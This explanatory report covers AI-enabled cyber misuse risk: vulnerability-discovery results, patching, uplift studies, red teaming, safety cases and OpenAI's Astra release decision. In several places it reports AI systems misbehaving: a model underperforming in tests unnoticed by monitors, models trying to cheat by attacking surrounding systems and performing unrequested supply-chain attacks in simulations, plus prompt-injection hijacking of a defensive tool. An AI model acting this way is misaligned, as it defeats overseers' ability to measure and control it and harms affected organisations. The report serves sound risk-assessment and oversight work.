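False alarms take time from people who already have too little. Outside reviewers and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated as high or critical. About 9% were not real, 28% were real but less serious, and 62% deserved the rating. A team relying on the model's ratings would have expected about 60% more urgent work than it had.

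A defensive AI tool can itself become a weakness. An attacker could hijack a tool through text in a log file and, if the tool has permission to disconnect computers, use it to shut down a hospital ward. The hospital should at first let the tool only recommend actions, then allow it to carry out those that staff can reverse quickly.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing is the largest published test of whether AI-assisted discovery makes software safer. It started with about 50 partners, which found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in a month. In a separate project, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May it had these results:

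| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked for unchecked reports, so not all of the 530 reported flaws are among the 1,094 confirmed ones. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Across all levels of severity, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, and 97 of those flaws (6%) had confirmed patches.

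Timing explains part of this, because software companies and researchers usually allow 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it, and many of these reports were only weeks old. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledges a shortage of people to check reports and write fixes, and several maintainers asked it to slow down. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only flaws already patched, it leaves out the slow cases and will rise as maintainers patch them.

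Companies that scan their own code do better at patching than open-source projects. Customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies pay their own programmers and don't have to coordinate with strangers, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers. The two sets of flaws may differ in severity, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that extra maintainers would reduce risk more than better tools for finding flaws would.

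Outsiders have had trouble checking the figures. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld details and effectively asked people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but an independent auditor could still check the totals. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Glasswing's public ledger after five months and found many discrepancies. The ledger had received only two bulk updates, and its dates did not show when findings had actually become public. VulnCheck nonetheless considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws. The published counts show a large backlog but are not precise enough to measure how fast it is shrinking.

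A patch also does nothing until someone installs it. None of these figures measure how many hospitals, banks or water companies are running the corrected software, the number that matters most for the threat model.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

If attackers build exploits faster, organisations have to install patches faster, and a rushed patch can break the system it was meant to protect. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

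The update contained new data for detecting threats, and CrowdStrike had not tried it on a small group of customers first. Afterwards the company began releasing such updates in stages. The incident shows that a product meant to protect computers can disable them on a very large scale, though we can't infer from one case how often hurried updates fail.

A hospital should still patch quickly, but it can install an urgent fix on a few machines first, watch them for some hours and then continue, with a tested way to restore the old version. Systems that face the internet should come first. A computer that controls medical equipment may need longer testing, and the hospital can isolate it from the rest of the network in the meantime. Network rules that block the likely attack also give staff more time to patch. These are established practices, but staff now have to carry them out many more times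 a month.

### Does a head start last?

The case for giving defenders early access rests on the expectation that attackers will soon have equally capable models. Defenders who get theirs first can find and fix flaws in important software before attackers exploit them, which protects every system that has the update from those flaws. Developers can also scan new code before they release it. Anthropic therefore expects software to become far safer in the long run, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they fix them.

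Mozilla's work on Firefox offers some evidence that AI scanning gives defenders an advantage. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, and its engineer Brian Grinstead says that each round of scanning has left fewer and subtler bugs. But in the same statement, quoted by Pogorelec, he says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, so code that an older model has searched thoroughly may still contain flaws that a newer one will find. Defenders will keep their advantage only if they continue to get each new model before attackers do and repair the flaws it finds.

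Patches can also help attackers. Google reported that attackers now use AI to work out what an update fixed and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a program, 900 install a patch within a week and the other 100 take three months. If attackers need one day to build an exploit, those 100 hospitals spend nearly three months exposed to a flaw that attackers might not otherwise have found. The patch was still worth releasing, but it helped the hospitals that had enough staff to install it quickly.

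Small organisations are often in the slower group, and the choice of partners can put them further behind. Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* argues that the approval process and price of Mythos widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

Starting with large firms was defensible, because a small clinic benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows. But the clinic benefits much less if its appointment software comes from a local supplier that no programme has reached. Anthropic has since broadened its support. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that about 150 more organisations were due to join Glasswing, provided they met security criteria. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing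 the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. In October, the company added free scans for open-source projects and a programme for critical infrastructure that includes on-site engineers.

More scanning will lengthen the queue unless some of this support also pays for repairs. Six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The head start is plausibly an advantage, but nobody has shown that it will last.

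### Counting defence against misuse

A provider may count defensive benefits against misuse risk if both concern the same harm. Fewer exploitable software flaws can offset an increase in break-ins, but not the risk of biological weapons or romance fraud. The provider should also count only the attacks that installed fixes prevent, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been recorded but not fixed.

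The hospital threat model put the yearly chance of a $200 million attack at 2% with other tools and 5% if the gang could use the provider's model. Suppose that limiting the model to verified defenders keeps the chance at 2.5%, because a few accounts will leak. The share of attacks that the defenders' fixes must prevent, just to return the risk to 2%, is:

1 − (risk without the model ÷ risk with it)

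This is 1 − (2 ÷ 5), or 60%, for general release and 1 − (2 ÷ 2.5), or 20%, for verified defenders. The early open-source results include so few confirmed patches that a provider would struggle to justify assuming 60%. Even to assume 20%, the provider would need evidence from hospitals about which fixes they had installed.

Providers should also compare levels of access, because much of the benefit doesn't require a general release. If verified maintainers can find and fix most of the flaws, a provider deciding whether to release the model to everyone should count only the extra fixes wider access would bring, for example from small suppliers and volunteers who would never apply to an access programme. Those extra fixes may be substantial, so a provider that restricts access should measure how many defenders it excludes.

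An average also hides who gains and who loses. A large hospital that patches within days may end up safer, while a small one that takes three months to patch faces more capable attackers with the same software. The provider should record these benefits and harms separately in its risk plan, with an estimate for organisations that patch late. When those estimates are uncertain, it is usually wiser to start with stricter access, because the provider can widen access later but can't take back exploits customers have already obtained.

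## Judging whether the safeguards are enough

Before a release, someone at the provider must decide whether to accept the risk that remains. Witte's draft for NIST uses two terms from ordinary risk management for this decision. Risk appetite is the general kind and amount of risk that an organisation will take to achieve its aims. Risk tolerance is a specific limit, such as no more than $5 million a year in added losses from cyberattacks.

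A hospital that accepts the remaining risk of its payment agent mostly risks its own money, but the provider of the flaw-finding model would be accepting a risk to hospitals and patients who had no say. That is a good reason to let outsiders check the provider's estimate of the risk, and arguably to let them set the limit on it.

### An invented example of residual risk

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make two attempts a year to extort money from a company. Without AI, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. With AI, each group makes four attempts and 10% succeed. The provider then adds safeguards, each of which removes 80% of the added harm when tested alone.

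| Situation | Calculation | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 × 2 × 5% × $2 million | $20 million |
| With AI and no safeguards | 100 × 4 × 10% × $2 million | $80 million |
| Added by AI | $80 million − $20 million | $60 million |
| Added harm left by one safeguard | $60 million × 20% | $12 million |
| Added harm left by two safeguards that fail independently | $60 million × 20% × 20% | $2.4 million |
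| Added harm left by two safeguards if the same attackers pass both | $60 million × 20% | $12 million |

With a tolerance of $5 million, the provider could release the model in one of the two-safeguard cases but not the other, even though each safeguard performs equally well alone in both cases. The provider therefore needs to measure what share of the attackers who beat the first safeguard also beat the second. If 60% do, the added harm is $60 million × 20% × 60% = $7.2 million, which is still over the tolerance.

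Safeguards, like the stages of a detection pipeline, overlap less when they use different information. An identity check and a text filter therefore make a better pair than two filters that check the same text.

The provider can't observe any of these numbers directly, so it has to estimate them from several kinds of evidence, each covering only part of the calculation.

### Capability tests

A capability test measures what a model can do without its safeguards. Testers switch them off, give the model good tools and set it tasks with results they can check, such as taking over a test machine.

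A test can prove that a model is able to do a task, but not that it is unable, because a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or instructions, or might have done badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, although this happened when testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A perfect score doesn't show how much harder a task the model could manage. OpenAI also worried that Astra's training data had included the answers, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and exploited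 two previously unreported flaws.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and which had no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, according to its report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The result is therefore good evidence of what someone could do with an unguarded copy, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do.

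NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Until those practices are established, a reader comparing two scores should check how many attempts each model had, which tools it could use and how long it could work.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much access to the model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups, give both the same task and time limit, and let only one group use the model. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might also be the more skilled ones.

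There is no settled official method for these studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), SP 2400-801, is a first public draft, open for comment from 24 November 2026 until 22 February.

A practical problem is that these studies can need many participants. In the invented example, AI raises the success rate from 5% to 10%. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. With 40 in each, they would expect two successes in one group and four in the other, which could easily happen by chance. Scoring progress through the steps of an attack gives researchers more information from each person, but they then have to assume that progress on the steps leads to success in the whole attack.

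Uplift is measured against a comparison group, and it will usually be smaller if that group can use other AI models than if it has only a search engine.

Participants also differ from criminals. A student who spends two days on an exercise for a fee may give up where a gang would continue for months. Researchers also can't ethically ask participants to attack a real hospital. Above all, an uplift study can't show how many more attacks people would attempt once attacks became easier.

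The results of uplift studies go out of date quickly, as the change between RAND's two studies of AI-assisted hacking showed. A provider that relies on such a study should check which model the participants used before looking at the result.

### Expert attempts and bug bounties

Capability tests and uplift studies usually measure the model without its safeguards. Providers test the safeguards by having specialists, called red teams, try to get past them as an attacker would.

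Real attackers may outnumber any red team and be more patient. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore recommends giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or filters with looser settings. It also recommends separating the testers from the people who built the safeguards, since the two groups might otherwise share blind spots.

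A red team can prove that a safeguard fails and estimate how much work it took to break, but it can't prove that no easier way exists. Google DeepMind also concedes that more research is needed on how the difficulty of reaching a dangerous ability relates to the overall risk. If an expert needs 40 hours to get past a filter, the provider still has to work out how many criminals would put in that much time.

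A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a way around the safeguards. It brings in people with methods the red team never considered, and it can run for as long as the product is on sale. But the company hears only from people who prefer its reward to what a criminal would pay, so a month without reports may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the reward is too small.

The black-market price of jailbreaks is useful evidence of whether safeguards are enough. If working jailbreaks become cheap, attackers no longer need the skill to find their own, even if the company's red team has noticed no change.

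### Evidence from live use

Only records from live use show what real attackers do with the finished product. They can reveal a route that no tester tried, such as the stolen keys in Anthropic's cases. But they leave out misuse the provider didn't detect and anything the attacker did elsewhere.

A clean record is weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. A year without a major attack is 95% likely if the yearly chance of one is 5%, and still 80% likely if the chance is 20%. A company therefore learns almost nothing from one quiet year about which figure is right.

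Providers can learn more by replaying a past incident against their safeguards. OpenAI did this after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Replays are useful for finding gaps, but they don't predict the next attack well because the testers already know what to look for.

### A safety case against misuse

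A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in one argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could give real help with a large-scale attack, so the developer has to argue that the safeguards are enough and can't argue that the model is too weak to help.

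The attackers in the example are novices with less than $30,000, each of whom spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. It sets a limit on the expected harm per year and chooses the route to harm that it will study.
2. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice on this route would make.
3. A red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records the hours spent and grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's).
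4. An uplift model converts those hours into expected harm.
5. If the added harm is below the limit, the developer releases the assistant and keeps testing it, perhaps through a bug bounty.
6. If the estimate rises towards the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

Account bans would interrupt the red team's work, so the developer tests them separately. The main team keeps its accounts, and each time the provider would have banned one, the developer adds the time another team needed to get a new account past the identity checks.

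The uplift model in the fourth step uses this formula:

expected harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The chance of success depends on how long the attacker keeps going. Safeguards leave the attacker's plan unchanged but make it take longer:

time needed with safeguards = time needed without them + time spent getting past them

For example, suppose that 100 days of work with an unguarded assistant gives a novice a 5% chance of success, and that bypassing the safeguards to get the same answers adds 150 days. If only one novice in ten would persist for the full 250 days, the safeguards remove most of the added risk, even though every safeguard can eventually be bypassed. The developer calculates the expected harm with the guarded assistant, subtracts the expected harm with no assistant, and compares the difference with its limit.

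Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure, in which a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working. With their example figures, risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out their attacks. A developer that reacts within one month would therefore be quick enough.

The argument depends on all of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence offered |
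|---|---|
| The assistant can raise this risk above the limit only by helping novices along the chosen route | Experts' reading of the capability tests |
| The test requests resemble real ones | Expert judgement |
| The tested safeguards are a fair stand-in for the real ones | The developer fixes jailbreaks more often in the test, which is fair only if novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day |
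| The testers are better at this than novices | Hiring for skill, large rewards for success and no shares in the company |
| The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | Arguments that deception and planted triggers are unlikely in this case |
| The estimate doesn't overstate the time that bans cost attackers | A separate test, adjusted by experts for illegal methods |
| The uplift model doesn't understate the current risk | Expert judgement |
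| The simulation doesn't understate how fast risk would rise after a failure | Expert judgement |
| The developer will act within a month | A written policy |
| The safeguards will stay in place | A written policy, and the view that no outsider is likely to want to remove them and be able to |

### The weakest premise

The claim about the uplift model's estimate of current risk is the weakest. The red team measures a number of hours, which others can check by repeating the test. The uplift model converts those hours into an estimate of harm, and the only evidence that this estimate is conservative is the opinion of experts, who also supply the model's inputs. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its six assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative.

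One of those assumptions, that the number of attempts per year is fixed, is hard to make conservative. In the invented example, AI doubles the number of attempts from 200 to 400, and the true added harm is $60 million. If the developer used 200 attempts throughout, it would calculate $20 million of harm without AI and $40 million with it, so the added harm would be only $20 million. Using 400 attempts throughout would still underestimate the added harm, because it gives $40 million without AI and $80 million with it, a difference of $40 million.

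A developer can correct this by using a separate number of attempts for each case. Someone then has to estimate how many people would turn to crime, or commit more of it, because AI made it easier, and none of the tests above measures that.

For the flaw-finding model, other premises fail first. A customer may need only one working exploit, so a month is far too long a reaction time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause great harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open question. The last claim in the table also fails, because an intelligence service might well want to steal the weights and run the model without its safeguards. The provider would need safeguards that stop the first dangerous answer and a separate argument about theft.

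Clymer and colleagues respond to such doubts by arguing that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that choosing the most cautious value for every input would raise too many false alarms. Both points are fair, but a developer should at least publish how far each input would have to move before the estimate crossed the limit. If a small change in one expert's guess would reverse the decision, the safety case isn't strong enough to support a release.

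### Quantitative models of cyber risk

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to make such estimates more rigorous. Its *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes dividing a route to harm into measurable steps and asking experts how a model's test results would change their estimate for each step. The first risk models have to rely heavily on expert opinion because there are few past AI-enabled attacks to learn from. According to the paper, the US nuclear regulator uses expert estimates in the same way for power plants.

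In December 2025 SaferAI published a general method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and applied it to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The second paper starts with a set of attack scenarios. For each, the modellers estimate the risk without AI, using the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK as the steps of the attack. They then choose indicators of AI ability, including scores on the cybersecurity tests Cybench and BountyBench, and estimate how the risk would change at different scores.

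The researchers compared the estimates made by people with those made by language models. Language models can fill in hundreds of values quickly and cheaply. However, ten answers from the same model are closer to one independent estimate than to ten, and a developer that relied on its own model would be using its product to help assess that product's safety.

The estimates go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. The network shows how new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can carry out a certain attack alone. The model then passes a test that 90% of such capable models would pass, but so would 20% of the others. The new probability is:

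(30% × 90%) ÷ (30% × 90% + 70% × 20%) = 66%

The resulting probability is much higher than before but well short of certainty, because models that can't carry out the attack sometimes pass the test too.

To show uncertainty, the modellers give each input a range. A computer picks a value from every range, calculates the harm and repeats this thousands of times. In the invented example, experts might think that each group will make three to six attempts a year with AI, that 6% to 15% will succeed, and that each success will cause $1 million to $4 million in harm. The total harm is then $18 million a year if all the low values are right and $360 million if all the high values are right.

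The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The 90% range for the result is about $33 million to $198 million if each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and each is as likely to be a given percentage too high as too low. But an expert who underestimates AI will probably underestimate both the number of attempts and the success rate. Errors in estimates can occur together, as failures of safeguards can, and a model that ignores this will give too narrow a range.

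Relying on test scores causes another problem. Once models reach the maximum score, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the indicator can't rise any further even if the risk does. Modellers then have to add a harder test and ask the experts again.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) applies similar mathematics, in the form of Bayesian networks, to setting thresholds meant to identify danger before it escalates. For instance, a company could decide not to release a model if there is more than a 10% chance that the added harm exceeds $50 million. Such a rule takes account of the whole range of estimates, so a company can't meet it just by showing that the average estimate is low.

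Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that would continually update a risk estimate while an AI system runs and compare it with a fixed "risk budget". Their system traces risk to data, hardware and models but not to attackers, so it would need considerable changes before a provider could use it to assess the risk of misuse.

These models are most useful for finding which guess matters most. In the invented example, the loss per success has the widest range, so better records from hospitals and insurers would narrow the estimate more than another round of AI tests would. The totals are too uncertain to justify a release when they fall anywhere near the limit.

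### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI faced this decision with Astra in August 2026. Its policy reserves the Critical level of cyber risk for models that can attack well-defended systems without a person guiding each step, and no earlier OpenAI model had reached it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Paused reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks for rewards, for two weeks on its latest models |
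| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow within days |

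Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that the delay could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. But the two-week pause followed the break-in, which did not involve Astra, so concern about Astra's own abilities was only one of the reasons.

The most useful part of the decision was that OpenAI acted once it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, without waiting for proof. If it had waited, staff would have spent weeks using a Critical model under weaker controls.

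OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work.

The evidence that Astra was dangerous is strong, and it goes beyond the ExploitBench results. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and OpenAI reports that it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it combined the flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control.

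There is less published evidence that the safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves 8.5% of the requests for the classifiers and account monitoring to catch. In similar tests in the system card, attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so those models' low scores partly reflect how OpenAI chose the prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes Astra's score more convincing.

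OpenAI also retested old jailbreaks, ran new automated attacks and had people inside and outside the company look for weaknesses. It made the model refuse more kinds of cyber requests from accounts it considers risky, and at first limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work.

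From this, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its announcement doesn't estimate how much harm remains, state a limit or report how often attackers who beat the refusals also beat the classifiers. The conclusion may well be right, and the restricted access makes it more plausible, but an outsider can't follow the reasoning from the evidence to the decision, as a safety case would allow. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate sections on threat modelling and safeguards, so readers can at least compare the two.

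### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the results and stood to profit from the release. Every developer with its own framework is in the same position. Even honest staff may find it hard to conclude that months of work should not be released, and they will naturally test for the dangers they have already thought of.

Developers can point out that they know their models best and sometimes decide against their own interests. OpenAI, for example, delayed a valuable product and published the reason. That is some evidence of good faith, but a sincere company can still misjudge its safeguards.

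External review is the usual remedy, and Astra shows why it is worth having. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test in which a model facing very difficult hacking tasks could cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra never did. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives 48% for Sol in what appears to be the same test.)

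AISI also tested Astra before its public release, using its own simulated hacking exercises, and got a less reassuring result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. Both organisations had switched off safeguards that would normally block such actions.

These tests concern a model's own behaviour, not misuse by customers, and both results can be correct because the situations differed. But a reader who had only OpenAI's figures would have thought the problem had nearly gone. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a statement to its system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to tests of misuse safeguards.

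Governments also test safeguards against misuse. According to brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025, in a programme not tied to any single launch. By September 2025, CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating OpenAI's models in cyber and other areas of national security. Government testers can use classified knowledge of real attackers, and the company doesn't pay them.

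Governments depend on AI companies for access. An official told Axios that OpenAI voluntarily informed the White House about the Astra delay, and when cooperation is voluntary, a company can also choose what to show. Governments also have their own interests, such as helping national companies or keeping a useful hacking tool, and their decisions can be just as open to dispute as a company's. In June, export controls took Anthropic's models offline over a bypass that Anthropic later judged almost harmless.

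A review is more useful when the reviewers choose the tests, see the failures as well as the final scores, and receive the same pay whatever they find. They should also publish before the model is released. AISI's account of Astra's unrequested attacks came out 25 days after release, when customers were already using the model. Each report should specify which safeguards were on, because a test of the unguarded model can't show whether the safeguards work.

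A smaller provider may not be able to get a government institute's attention. The company behind the flaw-finding model could instead hire an outside firm to test whether the attackers who beat one safeguard also beat the next, and ask hospitals how much added risk they would tolerate. Whoever accepts the remaining risk should sign for a particular model, set of safeguards and group of customers. The acceptance should lapse when any of those changes, or when somebody finds a jailbreak in much less time than estimated.
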